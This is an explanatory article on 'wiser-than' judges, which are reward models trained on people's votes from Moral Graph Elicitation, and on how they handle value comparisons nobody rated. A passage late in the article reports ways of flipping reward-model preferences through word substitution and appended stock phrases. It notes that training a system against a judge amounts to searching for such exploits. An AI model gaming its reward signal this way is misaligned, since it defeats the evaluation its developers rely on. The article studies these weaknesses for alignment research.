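# Learned "wiser-than" judges and value comparisons nobody has rated

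## What is a "wiser-than" judge, and which comparisons has nobody rated?

A "wiser-than" judge is a machine-learning model that takes two written values and a situation and picks the value that would be wiser to act on in that situation. It is trained on the votes of people who made the same kind of choice between pairs of values. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with what people want or care about. Developers could use such a judge to train other systems, for instance by rewarding a chatbot whenever its answers express the wiser value. The judge would then have to compare many pairs of values that no person had voted on, and training would favor whatever it scored highly, even when its verdict was wrong.

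*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposed a way to collect the votes, called Moral Graph Elicitation. The work came from the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, with funding from OpenAI. The method aims to produce an "alignment target", which is data that developers can turn into an objective for training a model. The researchers built one with 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and left the training for later.

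### Values cards, contexts and edges

Each participant starts from a question that someone might ask a chatbot. In the three questions used in the trial, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework, and someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. A chatbot then interviews the participant about what a good answer should take into account. It steers away from slogans and asks what the participant has paid attention to in their own choices.

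The interview produces a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The list includes only things that matter to the person for their own sake. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of choosing a restaurant for meeting an old friend. Looking for a place that allows intimacy expresses a value, while checking that the place is open is only useful. The format also separates different values that share a name. "Honesty" becomes several cards, with one about stating how strong the evidence is, another about speaking so that the other person cannot easily misunderstand, and a third about whether one's words feel true to oneself.

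A context is a short phrase for the morally relevant feature of a situation, such as "when advising someone in distress". An edge connects two cards when people broadly agree that one is wiser than the other in a given context. Cards and edges together form the moral graph.

In the technical sense used here, a person considers value A "wiser" than value B in a context if, once they have learned to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B there. That can happen because A clarifies what was important about B, an idea that Klingefjord and colleagues take from the philosopher Charles Taylor. It can also happen because A balances B against something else that matters, an idea that comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. For example, someone who has learned when honesty should come before tact, and when it should not, no longer needs a bare rule of honesty.

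The definition needs no master principle such as maximizing happiness, because it only compares two values in one situation. It also allows two values to be unranked if neither makes the other unnecessary. But it describes someone who has learned to live by the new value, and voters may not have done so. They judge a fictional person's change of heart from a story that GPT-4 wrote, so their votes are indirect evidence that one value is wiser by this definition.

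One example comes from the homework question, in the context "when motivation is an issue". The card "Inspiring Discipline" directs attention to role models, strategies for instilling discipline and the sense of achievement that disciplined action brings. The card "Igniting Curiosity" directs attention to moments when someone's eyes light up, signs of genuine interest and chances to guide people toward their passions. Participants agreed that moving from discipline to curiosity is a gain in wisdom. The reasoning is that both cards serve personal growth and achievement, but curiosity does so more effectively. This is disputable, since plenty of people who love astronomy still need discipline to finish a degree in it. The edge records the voters' agreement, which is what a judge would learn.

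Participants did not rank "Igniting Curiosity" above or below a card about fostering a healthy family environment. Both seemed important in their own way, and no obvious third value explained when each should apply. Klingefjord and colleagues call a move between two such values a shift in focus rather than a gain in wisdom.

### How a reward model turns votes into scores

A moral graph can rank values without any machine learning. Klingefjord and colleagues run PageRank on it, the algorithm behind Google's early web search, which ranks a page by the links that lead to it. If one voter judges A wiser than B, and another judges D wiser than A, some of the support for A passes to D. The card with the highest total in a context ranks first. PageRank can only rank cards and contexts already in the graph, while a learned judge also produces verdicts on new ones because it works from their wording.

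The usual tool for this is a reward model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes reward models as neural networks that approximate human preferences by mapping text to a single number. Developers normally have annotators mark the better answer in pairs of chatbot answers, fit the reward model to those marks, and then train a chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. For a wiser-than judge, the text would be a values card and a context, and the annotator's mark would be a wisdom vote.

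Voters never supply numbers, only winners, so the method needs a rule that links scores to votes. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. Write r(a, c) for the score of value a in context c. Then

P(a beats b in c) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b, c) − r(a, c)))

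Equal scores give a chance of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Adding the same amount to every score in a context doesn't change these chances, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores in the same context.

Training adjusts the network until the votes that people actually cast look as probable as possible. For N votes, with w the winning value and l the losing value in each, the quantity to minimize is

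Loss = −(1/N) × the sum over all votes of log P(w beats l in c)

If the network scores curiosity one point above discipline, a vote for curiosity adds 0.31 to the total loss and a vote for discipline adds 1.31. After each batch of votes, training adjusts the network's weights to lower the total. The less likely a vote was under the network's scores, the more it moves the weights. Where voters split 60 to 40, the loss is lowest at a lead of about 0.4 points, the logarithm of 60/40, so a reward model can in principle reproduce how strongly voters agree as well as which value they prefer.

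In the original statistical model, every item has its own score, estimated from its wins and losses, and an item that never competes has no score. A reward model replaces this table of scores with one network that computes a score from text. The same weights are used to score every card, including cards that nobody has voted on. The judge can therefore give a verdict on an unrated comparison, meaning a pair of values that nobody has voted on in the given context.

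The formula cannot represent the answer "these two are not comparable". In the trial, people could reply that they were unsure, but a developer would have to discard those replies or count them as half a win for each side. A score difference near zero would then be hard to interpret, because the two values might be equally wise, the voters might have split, or the question might have made no sense.

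### Two proposals for training on a moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues sketch two ways to use the graph to train a model. In one, developers generate several answers to a user's question, identify the moral context and look up the top-ranked value for that context. Annotators or a language model then rate how well each answer adheres to that value, helped by the card's list of what an answer should attend to. The procedure repeats at every turn of a conversation because the context can change. For example, someone who began by asking for advice may start to panic, and a different value then applies.

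In this design, PageRank picks the wisest value before training begins, and the reward model learns only whether an answer fits that value. The model never has to compare two unfamiliar values, but it depends on correctly matching new situations to the contexts in the graph.

The other proposal trains a reward model directly on the wisdom orderings. Developers write or generate one answer for each value that applies in a context, then order the answers by their values' positions in the graph. Each ordered pair becomes a training comparison. This comes closer to a wiser-than judge, but if "position" means the PageRank score, some pairs will have an order that no one voted for, because PageRank infers it from other votes. The reward model is also trained on answers instead of cards, so its scores can reflect how well the answers are written as well as differences between the values. A wiser-than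 judge in the strict sense would learn from the votes on the cards themselves.

The researchers tested neither proposal and wrote that judging their viability required more work. The Meaning Alignment Institute's earlier plan, *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, from August 2023, breaks the reward model into three tasks: finding the parts of the graph that are morally similar to a new prompt, choosing the wisest values in those parts, and estimating how well an answer carries them out. The institute thought only choosing the values would be seriously difficult. It suspected that existing models could already judge moral similarity well, and that a small amount of human data would confirm this. That guess matters a great deal for unrated comparisons, because a judge has to rely mostly on their similarity to rated cases.

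### How many comparisons are missing

The trial produced 85 distinct values and 100 edges. Eighty-five values make 85 × 84 / 2 = 3,570 pairs, so at most 2.8% of the pairs have an edge, and fewer if two edges join the same pair in different contexts. One value can be wiser than another in only some contexts, so each pair can be compared once per context. Ten contexts would give 35,700 possible comparisons, and 100 edges would cover less than 0.3% of them.

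Evidence from the participants suggests that many comparisons across questions make sense to people, even though a card about abortion advice, for example, seems to have little to do with a question about weapons. Participants also had to choose, from a mixture of cards, which values would be wise for their own question. They picked cards from other questions about as often as cards from their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the times a card appeared). The software had preselected cards close in theme to the participant's own value, so the result does not extend to every pair of cards.

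A missing edge can also mean that people voted and did not agree. According to *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report on the trial, the institute dropped a pair that had enough votes if a substantial minority thought the edge should point the other way, or if the answers were spread too widely over the four options (wiser, less wise, unrelated and unsure). Outright disagreement was rare. Of 71 candidate edges with enough votes, the institute removed two because voters disputed the direction, and Klingefjord and colleagues put unresolved conflicts at about 4%. The count of 71 candidates does not match the 100 edges in the later paper. If the lower figure is right, under 2% of the pairs have an edge.

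Most of the gap comes from pairs that no participant was asked about. Each participant voted on three stories, so 500 people cast at most 1,500 votes. Even if every vote had been on a different pair, 2,070 of the 3,570 pairs would have received no votes. The true number must be much higher, because a pair needed multiple votes to become an edge. The rated pairs were also not a random sample, because a language model grouped values that might plausibly be wiser or less wise versions of each other, and participants voted on pairs from those groups.

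More participants alone would not close the gap. Collecting fifteen votes on every pair, in a single context, would take 53,550 votes, or 17,850 people at three votes each. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of values. The institute hoped to expand from three questions to 100, which would yield about 2,800 cards and four million pairs if questions kept adding new values at the trial's rate. Overlap between questions would lower these figures, but the share of pairs with a vote would still fall as the graph grew.

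### Four grades of unrated comparison

Unrated comparisons vary in how far they are from anything people have voted on. The examples in the table build on the discipline and curiosity cards, and all but the rated pair are hypothetical.

| Grade | What people have rated | Example of what the judge must decide |
|---|---|---|
| New pair | Both values, but never against each other | "Inspiring Discipline" against a card that voters have compared only with "Igniting Curiosity" |
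| New context | The same pair, in a different context | Discipline against curiosity when a child's safety is at stake, after votes only on "when motivation is an issue" |
| New value | At most one of the two values | "Igniting Curiosity" against a card that a person or an AI system wrote after the voting ended |
| Beyond the raters | Nothing that would settle the matter, since people could not reliably assess the value even if asked | A value for a system that talks with hundreds of millions of people at once |

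The grades can combine, as when a new value turns up in a new context. For a new pair, a new context or an ordinary new value, researchers can check the judge by collecting the missing votes from people, which is slow and costs money but works. This check fails for a value beyond the raters, because people can vote on it without being able to know which value is wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a future superintelligent system could add edges to the graph that people could then double-check. They also concede that the graph may do poorly in contexts where no human has yet become wise.

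New values matter especially when the judge serves as a training signal, because a system trained to raise its score will produce wordings that no voter has seen. Stronger optimization can make those wordings less like the rated cards. Researchers call it overoptimization when a system is optimized past the point where true quality stops rising.

### What has been built

In 2024 Edelman and Klingefjord released the Meaning Alignment Institute's chatbot *WiseLLama-8B*, a further-trained version of Meta's open model LLaMa-3.1-8B-Instruct. They collected and generated user questions that they call harmful, heavy and exploratory. They then used a chain of prompts to have a language model reason about each user's situation, name what deserved attention in it, and write an answer on that basis, with tags marking which passages express which value. They trained WiseLLama to imitate these conversations,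 and then used direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

WiseLLama shows that a model can produce answers in the vocabulary of values cards. It is weak evidence of how a wiser-than judge would behave, because it does not compare values and was trained on synthetic conversations, not people's wisdom votes.

The Meaning Alignment Institute has also made a program, described in *Wise AI*, that compares two ways of responding to a moral situation and automatically evaluates which is wiser. It rates responses, though, and the institute mentions no training on participants' votes. The chatbot prototype in the same code collection is a chain of prompts for GPT-4.

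A larger moral graph was part of the plan from the start. In *Wise AI*, a grant proposal for the follow-up work, Klingefjord promised an open-source model, a dataset for wisdom alignment and an academic paper. The proposal listed as one likely cause of failure that a moral graph might have to be bigger than expected before it improved on existing methods. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications* describes the project as a "large-scale synthetic moral graph", with fine-tuning of an open model to follow. WiseLLama came out without an accompanying paper.

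By the end of 2025, training a model on the moral graph was still a proposal. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) write in *Full-Stack Alignment* that the winning values "could then be used" to generate or select a chatbot's answers, but that this step is not part of Moral Graph Elicitation. They list "few existing implementations" among the problems of the wider family of methods that includes Moral Graph Elicitation. The Meaning Alignment Institute lists posts up to February 2026, and none of their titles announces a trained judge. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published reward model trained on people's wisdom votes, and so no measurement of how accurate one would be.

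Evidence about wiser-than judges therefore has to come from similar models, mainly reward models that learned which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Both are networks fitted to pairwise choices, so findings about how reward models fail plausibly apply to wiser-than judges too. Accuracy figures are less safe to apply, because preferring one answer to another is a different task from deciding whether one value makes another unnecessary, and voters may be less reliable at the second.

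## What settles the judge's verdict on a pair nobody rated?

When nobody has voted on a pair of values, the judge's verdict depends on votes about other pairs, the formula that turns votes into scores, and what the network already associates with the wording of the cards. Each of these can affect the verdict for reasons that have little to do with wisdom.

### What a vote records

Participants in the moral graph trial saw each pair of value cards next to a story that GPT-4 had written about someone moving from one value to the other. Following a series of prompts, GPT-4 named something meaningful that both values were really about, explained what the person now understood about the old value, and reworked the items on the old card to suit the new one. Participants read the finished story and said whether the person had become wiser.

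In the story about discipline and curiosity, the narrator used to stick to routines and often felt "exhausted and uninspired". Then a conversation with a friend about astronomy led to hours of absorbed research that the narrator didn't have to force. Another writer could just as easily describe someone who kept dropping one hobby for the next out of curiosity, until they learned some discipline and built a telescope. If the same voters approved of both stories, their votes would reflect the storytelling more than the values.

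Klingefjord and colleagues designed the prompts so that the stories would imply a gain in wisdom, because they did not want people to vote simply for the value they preferred. They concede that this makes the method susceptible to "model bias", and they leave open how far a convincing story can sway participants. They suggest that real stories from participants' chats might replace the generated ones in future. The Meaning Alignment Institute raised a similar worry in its 2023 report, arguing that a future superintelligent system that adds to the graph must not be able to produce moral reasoning that "sounds good" for any arbitrary transition. GPT-4's stories should meet the same condition, since the votes depend on them.

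A judge trained on the cards and the votes doesn't get the stories as input. If GPT-4 happens to write more moving stories about personal growth than about duty, the judge will learn to rate cards about growth as wiser, including in pairs nobody rated. Participants also voted only on pairs that a language model had picked as plausible, so the training data contains few pairs of unrelated values, while many unrated pairs are probably of that kind.

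### How votes on other pairs produce a verdict

Suppose 80% of voters judge B wiser than A, 80% judge C wiser than B, and nobody has compared A with C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, or a score lead of about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4). Leads add up along a chain, so the odds multiply. The model therefore predicts that 94% of voters would judge C wiser than A (odds of 16 to 1). After five such steps, the prediction is 99.9% (odds of 1,024 to 1). The judge thus predicts a larger majority for the two ends of the chain, which nobody has compared, than for any pair that people voted on.

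The confidence grows because Bradley-Terry treats the votes of the 20% who dissent at each step as noise, as if all voters shared one ranking and sometimes made mistakes. But the dissenters may have different rankings. If the same 20% of people reject every step, then 80% prefer the last value to the first, however long the chain is. If different people reject each step, the share can be much lower. The table compares the prediction with the lowest share possible when each voter has their own consistent ranking.

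| Steps, each with 80% agreement | Bradley-Terry prediction for the last value over the first | Lowest possible share of voters who agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94% | 60% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 40% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 20% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 0% |

The bottom row can occur if a different fifth of the voters rejects each step. With the six values numbered from 1 to 6, someone who rejects the step from 3 to 4 can rank them, from least to most wise, as 4, 5, 6, 1, 2, 3. This ranking accepts the other four steps but still puts value 6 below value 1. If everyone ranks the values in this rotated way, the judge is 99.9% sure that value 6 is wiser than value 1, and every voter disagrees. The case is contrived, and real voters are likely to fall somewhere between the extremes. Still, the votes on the five steps are the same in all these cases, so we can't tell from them which case is true.

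Collecting more votes on the same steps would not help. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, worked out how far a score difference can stray from its true value because of chance in who voted and how. They treat the comparisons as an electrical network in which every vote is a wire. More votes on a pair lower the resistance between its two items, as does a second route between them, while a long chain of comparisons raises it. The error for a pair grows with the square root of this resistance, up to a correction for how well connected the whole network is.

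A chain of five equally well-sampled steps therefore has about 2.2 times the sampling error of one step, while the predicted lead is five times as large. If 12 of 15 votes are in favor at every step, a rough 95% interval for the chance that a voter picks the last value over the first runs from 98% to more than 99.9%. This interval covers only sampling error. Han and colleagues assume that the Bradley-Terry model is true, and their bound does not cover what happens when voters rank the values differently.

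A neural network will not reproduce these numbers exactly, because it has to fit all the cards with one set of weights, but the training loss pulls it toward them. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, advises reading the Bradley-Terry model as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process", and a verdict five steps from the nearest vote is too far away to count as local.

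### Whether "wiser than" carries over from pair to pair

The chain calculation assumes that "wiser than" is transitive, meaning that if B is wiser than A and C is wiser than B, then C is wiser than A. This sounds almost true by definition, because the trial defines a wiser value as one that makes the other unnecessary, and if C replaces B and B replaces A, C ought to replace A.

The reason one value replaces another can change from step to step. Suppose curiosity replaces discipline because it serves achievement better, and a card about playing together replaces curiosity because it also includes the people one is curious with. But someone who has learned to live by the last card may still need discipline to pass an exam. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, describes how human preferences form cycles when different attributes decide different comparisons.

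Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they assume transitivity. They say it seems to hold for at least one step, and they call for more research. Their evidence is a survey question in which participants saw their own value with two neighbors in the finished graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. When asked whether their value had ended up in a fair position, 89% said yes. That supports the links between the participant's value and each neighbor. It is only indirect evidence about how the two neighbors compare with each other, which transitivity is supposed to settle, because nobody was asked to compare them.

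The trial also produced only one small cycle, which is mildly encouraging but weak evidence, because even random votes would produce few. If all 85 values are in one connected piece, 84 of the 100 edges could join them without forming a loop, and the other 16 would each close one. If each loop is a separate triangle, random votes would give about four cycles, because arrows pointing at random turn a triangle into a cycle a quarter of the time. Longer loops would give fewer. A real test would need people's votes on many triangles in the same context.

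Other kinds of judge do produce cycles when researchers look for them. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers, includes a test of language models that compare answers two at a time. GPT-4o broke transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%. These models chose between answers to questions, so the figures are not direct evidence of how people compare values.

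*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) is closer to the subject, because its data include Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. It tests a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If 70% choose B over A and 80% choose C over B, then at least 80% should choose C over A. Every model violated this condition on every dataset, and random noise around a single ranking could not explain this. The preferences are again those of language models, but a wiser-than judge starts out as one, and the finding would matter even more to a developer who filled gaps in the graph with a model's own votes.

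### Pairs on which the votes are silent

Some pairs have no chain of comparisons linking them. When items fall into groups with no comparisons between them, Bong and Rinaldo (2021) write in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, "no amount of data" can settle the ranking of two items from different groups. Adding ten points to every score in one group leaves the predictions for all the votes unchanged.

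Most pairs in a moral graph are probably in this position, because votes count only within a context. If the trial's 100 edges were spread evenly over ten contexts, each context would have ten edges, which can connect at most eleven values, or 55 pairs. At least 3,515 of the 3,570 pairs in each context would then have no chain of votes between them. A neural network still gives every card a score. For these pairs, the difference between the two scores comes from how the network has learned to read the text, and a reader can't tell this from the scores.

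Scores from different contexts are not comparable either. A score of 3 for a value "when advising someone in distress" is not better than a score of 1 for another value "when motivation is an issue". This is harmless if developers only compare values within a context. But if a system can influence which context applies, for example by steering a conversation, training for a high score could favor whichever context has higher scores.

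Bradley-Terry also has no finite best score for a value that has never lost a comparison. A graph without cycles always has at least one such value, and Klingefjord and colleagues ignored the edges of their one cycle when they combined the votes. Raising an undefeated value's lead over a beaten rival from 3 points to 10 cuts the training loss from 0.05 to 0.00005, and a higher score always fits slightly better. In practice, developers stop training at some point or penalize large scores, and that choice partly determines how far the top value stands above the rest. Training on the individual votes, including the dissenting ones, helps because most values will then have lost at least once.

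Finally, participants compared some values and found neither wiser. For example, they saw a move between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment as a shift in focus. A judge that gives each value a single score ranks them anyway. If 80% of voters put curiosity above discipline and 60% put the family environment above discipline, curiosity scores 0.98 points higher than the family environment, and the judge predicts that 73% of people would call it wiser.

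Giving both values the same score would not solve this. Any small improvement to the curiosity card, such as a clearer third item, would then make the judge rate it wiser than the family card, but people who find the two values incomparable would probably still find them incomparable after the edit. The training data could make the problem worse. The Meaning Alignment Institute kept an edge only where voters agreed on a direction, so a judge trained on those edges would have no examples of two values that should stay unranked.

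### Alternatives to a single score

PageRank, which Klingefjord and colleagues used, avoids infinite scores and handles cycles, but it still ranks values that nobody has connected. In the standard version, every card starts with the same small amount of support and passes 85% of what it holds to the cards that beat it. Suppose B beats A and C beats B. If the starting amount is 1 unit, A has 1, B has 1.85 and C has 2.57. In an unconnected part of the graph where E beats D, E has 1.85. C outranks E only because people voted on a longer chain of weaker values below it.

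Another option is to drop scores and train a model that reads both cards together and estimates how many people would pick each one. Such a model can represent cycles. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of three people who each rank three answers consistently but whose pooled votes form a cycle. In the standard case, two thirds prefer B to A, two thirds prefer C to B, and two thirds prefer A to C. A model that gives each answer a single score can only make all three equal and predict 50% for every pair, while a pairwise model can learn the actual 67%.

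A cycle has no winner, so a developer also needs a different goal for training. The usual choice is a Nash equilibrium, which here means a mixture of values that no rival beats more than half the time. For the three-way cycle, the equilibrium is to act on each value a third of the time, and it is far from obvious that this is wise. Unlike a single score, a pairwise model doesn't force the verdict on A against C to fit the verdicts on the comparisons that link them, so its verdicts on unrated pairs depend even more on the text.

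The judge could also be allowed to leave a pair unranked. The trial already collected suitable votes for training this, since participants could call two values unrelated or say they were unsure. A developer could train the judge to predict all four answers and withhold the reward when "unrelated" is the most likely one. This would probably work best on pairs similar to ones that people have called unrelated. For an unfamiliar card, the judge would have to guess from the wording whether to abstain.

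| Method | Long chain of votes | Cycle | No chain of votes | Neither value wiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score from a network | Confidence grows with length | Evens out the scores | Guesses from wording | Ranks them anyway |
| PageRank | Passes support along the chain | Shares support around the loop | Ranks by support gathered elsewhere | Ranks them anyway |
| Pairwise model | No fixed rule | Can represent it | Guesses from wording | Can predict an even split |
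| Pairwise model that can abstain | No fixed rule | Can represent it | Guesses, or abstains | Can leave them unranked |

### What happens when voters disagree

Every method that learns one answer from many people has to combine their conflicting judgments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied how standard reward models do this. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a vote but is missing from the model's input, such as who the voter is or how they understood the question. ("Context" has a different meaning in the moral graph.) For a wiser-than judge, the GPT-4 story and each voter's experience of the situation would be hidden context.

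Bradley-Terry training with hidden context provably ranks items by Borda count, an old voting rule. An item's Borda count is the average share of voters who prefer it to each of the other items. This ranking can contradict a direct vote between two items. Suppose 60% of voters rank card A wisest, then B, then C, while 40% rank B wisest, then C, then A. In a direct vote between A and B, 60% choose A. But A's average is 60%, because it wins 60% of the vote against both B and C, while B's average is 70%, because it wins 40% against A and 100% against C. The reward model therefore scores B above A. If C were removed from the pool, it would score A above B.

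So the verdict on two cards can depend on which other cards people happened to write. The proof assumes unlimited votes spread evenly over all pairs. The moral graph trial fell far short of that, and its software chose which pairs people saw. When pairs are sampled unevenly, the verdict also depends on which other cards each card was compared with.

Borda count also ignores how much is at stake for each voter. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Low-income users may then lose their way to pay for college, while the majority gains only a little convenience. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can fix this from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because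 comparisons record which option each person prefers but not by how much.

Something similar could happen to a value that matters greatly to a few people. A card about letting someone grieve without trying to cheer them up might seem less wise to most voters but obviously right to those who have lost a child. Intense views could be given more weight, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Borda count also gives voters a reason to misreport their views, for instance by ranking a strong rival of their favorite card last.

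They tested a partial remedy on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot answers and others the more harmless one. A standard reward model, trained without data on which question each rater had answered, scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The figure was 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness votes. They then trained models that output a range of possible scores for each answer, and compared answers by the low end of the range. The better of these models scored the harmful answer higher for only 13.4% of the prompts. It predicted which answer raters found more helpful with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

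A wiser-than judge could use the same method to mark cards that split its voters. A wide range would be a reason for caution, or for asking more people. But the range measures disagreement among voters, and the researchers stress that it does not measure uncertainty from too little data. A strange new card could get a narrow range because it resembles cards that everyone agreed on.

It is also hard to tell afterwards what kinds of voters there were. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that pairwise votes alone cannot identify the types of voter in a mixed group, and that rankings of three or more items are necessary. Asking participants to rank three cards in one context would therefore reveal more than asking them about three unrelated pairs, and would also check transitivity.

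### When wording and wisdom coincide

So far the votes have left gaps because of which pairs people rated. A judge can also learn the wrong lesson from pairs they did rate. Suppose that in every training pair the wiser card is also the more abstract one. It speaks of "openness to what is emerging", and the less wise card speaks of tidying the kitchen. Let the judge compute its score lead as

lead = a × (difference in wisdom) + b × (difference in abstractness)

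with both differences equal to 1 whenever the wiser card comes first. Only the sum a + b affects the predictions on these pairs. One judge has a = 2 and b = 0, so it responds to wisdom. Another has a = 0 and b = 2, so it responds to abstract wording. Both have a lead of 2 on every training pair and expect 88% of voters to choose the wiser card. Their accuracy on held-out pairs is equal too, as long as those pairs come from the same source.

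Suppose the three judges compare a pair nobody has rated. One card is wise and plainly worded: "Notice whether she asked for advice or just wanted to tell someone." The other is abstract and less wise: "Moments of alignment with the deeper unfolding of growth." The difference in wisdom is 1 and the difference in abstractness is −1. The judge that responds to wisdom has a lead of 2 and gives the plain card 88%. The judge that responds to wording has a lead of −2 and gives it 12%. The judge with a = b = 1 has a lead of 0 and gives each card 50%. More votes on pairs like those already rated would not distinguish the three judges, because the differences in wisdom and abstractness are equal in all those pairs. Only votes on pairs where the two differences are unequal can distinguish them.

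The moral graph has some protection against this shortcut. The Meaning Alignment Institute wanted edges to lead toward more comprehensive values rather than more general ones, and its card-writing process was meant to keep all cards at roughly the same level of detail. But other coincidences could remain. GPT-4 helped write both the cards and the stories, and some turns of phrase may be more common on cards that it can write a good story about.

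Reward models for chatbots pick up on surface features. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes two ways of reversing their preferences without changing what the answers say. In one, GPT-4o repeatedly replaced words at the points where the reward model was most sensitive, until the preference flipped. In the other, the researchers appended a stock warning to the better answer, saying it might be harmful or misleading, and a stock sentence to the worse one, calling it helpful and safe. The paper attributes the reversals to features that predict votes well in training but easily fail when the wording changes. Because the researchers searched for wordings that cause reversals, the examples show that these exist but not how often they would come up by chance. Training a system to raise its score from a judge would also be a search for such wordings.

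### What the network brings from pretraining

If several judges fit the votes equally well, other factors must determine which one training produces. One is that networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, and abstract wording is surely simpler to detect than wisdom. Another is the language model that the judge is built on. Developers usually make a reward model by taking a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text and adjusting it to fit the votes.

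Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured how much of the starting model remains in a reward model. They took ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, and had each score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They summarized the scores using lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (success, skill, freedom) and with communion (love, family, friendship). On 27 positive versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On 27 negative versions, such as those asking for "the worst thing ever", the pattern reversed, which fits the same difference in values. In an earlier study, a Gemma-based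 model gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and a Llama-based one to forms of "Freedom", although the same developer trained both on the same preference data.

To find the source of the difference, the researchers looked at the language models before any reward training. On the positive questions, Llama already gave a higher probability to agency words, and Gemma gave a higher probability to communion words. The researchers also trained reward models from both language models, using identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training, but with about 77,000 comparisons it stopped shrinking a third of the way through and never closed.

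More data reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma, but in these experiments a substantial reduction took about 100,000 comparisons or more. Even that was not enough for reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen models, which leaned toward communion more strongly than Gemma did. Another pair of reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

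The participants in the moral graph trial cast at most 1,500 votes. If a wiser-than judge needed as many comparisons as these reward models to reduce this one bias, those votes would be less than a sixtieth of what it needed. This comparison is rough because Christian and colleagues scored single words, trained only small models of two to three billion parameters themselves, and used votes on chatbot answers. Votes directly about values might correct a bias faster. But values differ in many ways besides agency and communion, and correcting several biases at once may take more data.

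The choice between curiosity and a healthy family environment is close to this divide, since one card is about a child's own interests and the other is about relationships. Participants did not rank the two, so the votes give a judge no reason to prefer either. A judge built on Llama might well prefer curiosity and one built on Gemma the family environment, even if both had learned from the same votes and predicted held-out votes equally well.

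## How accurate are learned judges on comparisons unlike their training data?

Nobody has published a wiser-than judge, so estimates of how accurate one would be have to come from reward models for chatbot answers and from models that predict moral judgments. The accuracy of both kinds of model depends heavily on how the new cases differ from the training data. Models have scored above 90% on new examples from the same source as their training data, and close to chance on examples that researchers designed to expose a weakness.

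### Whether people carry values from one question to another

The moral graph trial tested transfer in people, not in a model. Participants picked cards from other questions about as often as cards from their own (38.3% and 38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues reasoned that if the cards did not generalize, participants would have picked only cards from their own question.

The way the software chose the cards limits this result. It took the 12 cards people had picked most often when shown them, added the 12 newest, and showed each participant the six closest in theme to their own. Someone who had written about respecting a young woman's own judgment would probably see the homework question's cards about independence, and few about weighing evidence. So the finding that people consider values portable across three questions covers only values that are popular or new, and close to ones they already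 hold.

Participants also picked cards one at a time instead of judging which of two was wiser, and no model was used to predict their choices. A judge could correctly treat curiosity as relevant to a new question but still rank it wrongly against the other relevant values.

### When the request changes and the answers stay the same

A "new context" comparison tests whether a judge can change its verdict on the same two values when the situation changes. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested reward models on a similar problem. For each task, language models wrote four answers in different styles, then four versions of the request, each making a different answer the right one. For example, when the task is to define armed robbery, the terse, formal answer is right for someone who wants a precise legal definition, and the casual, wordy one is right for someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers.

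Zhou and Li ran 24 reward models and scoring methods on 1,097 such sets. The best picked the right answer from four options 49.27% of the time, and the highest accuracy on pairs was 69.97%. A judge that ignored the request and always ranked the four answers in the same order would score exactly 25% on the four-way choice and 50% on pairs, because each answer is right for one request in four. The best four-way score was about a third of the way from that baseline to a perfect score.

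The benchmark also words each request in three ways. The reward model with the best accuracy on pairs ranked all four answers in the same order under all three wordings in 58% of cases. Two models trained with direct preference optimization were about as stable (56% and 59%) but picked the right answer only about 30% of the time, so stability alone doesn't show that a judge is accurate. One would expect this pattern from judges that mostly disregard the request.

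A wiser-than judge with this weakness would rank values in nearly the same order in every context. It might put curiosity above discipline even when a child is about to run into the road. There is reason to expect better, because a wiser-than judge would learn from votes that each come with a context, whereas the reward models in RMGAP had learned a general sense of quality. But the requests in RMGAP nearly state the style they call for, while a phrase such as "when motivation is an issue" leaves much more to infer. The RMGAP data are also synthetic and concern style. Language models did most of the quality control, and people inspected a fifth of the sets, so some of the measured errors may be errors in the benchmark.

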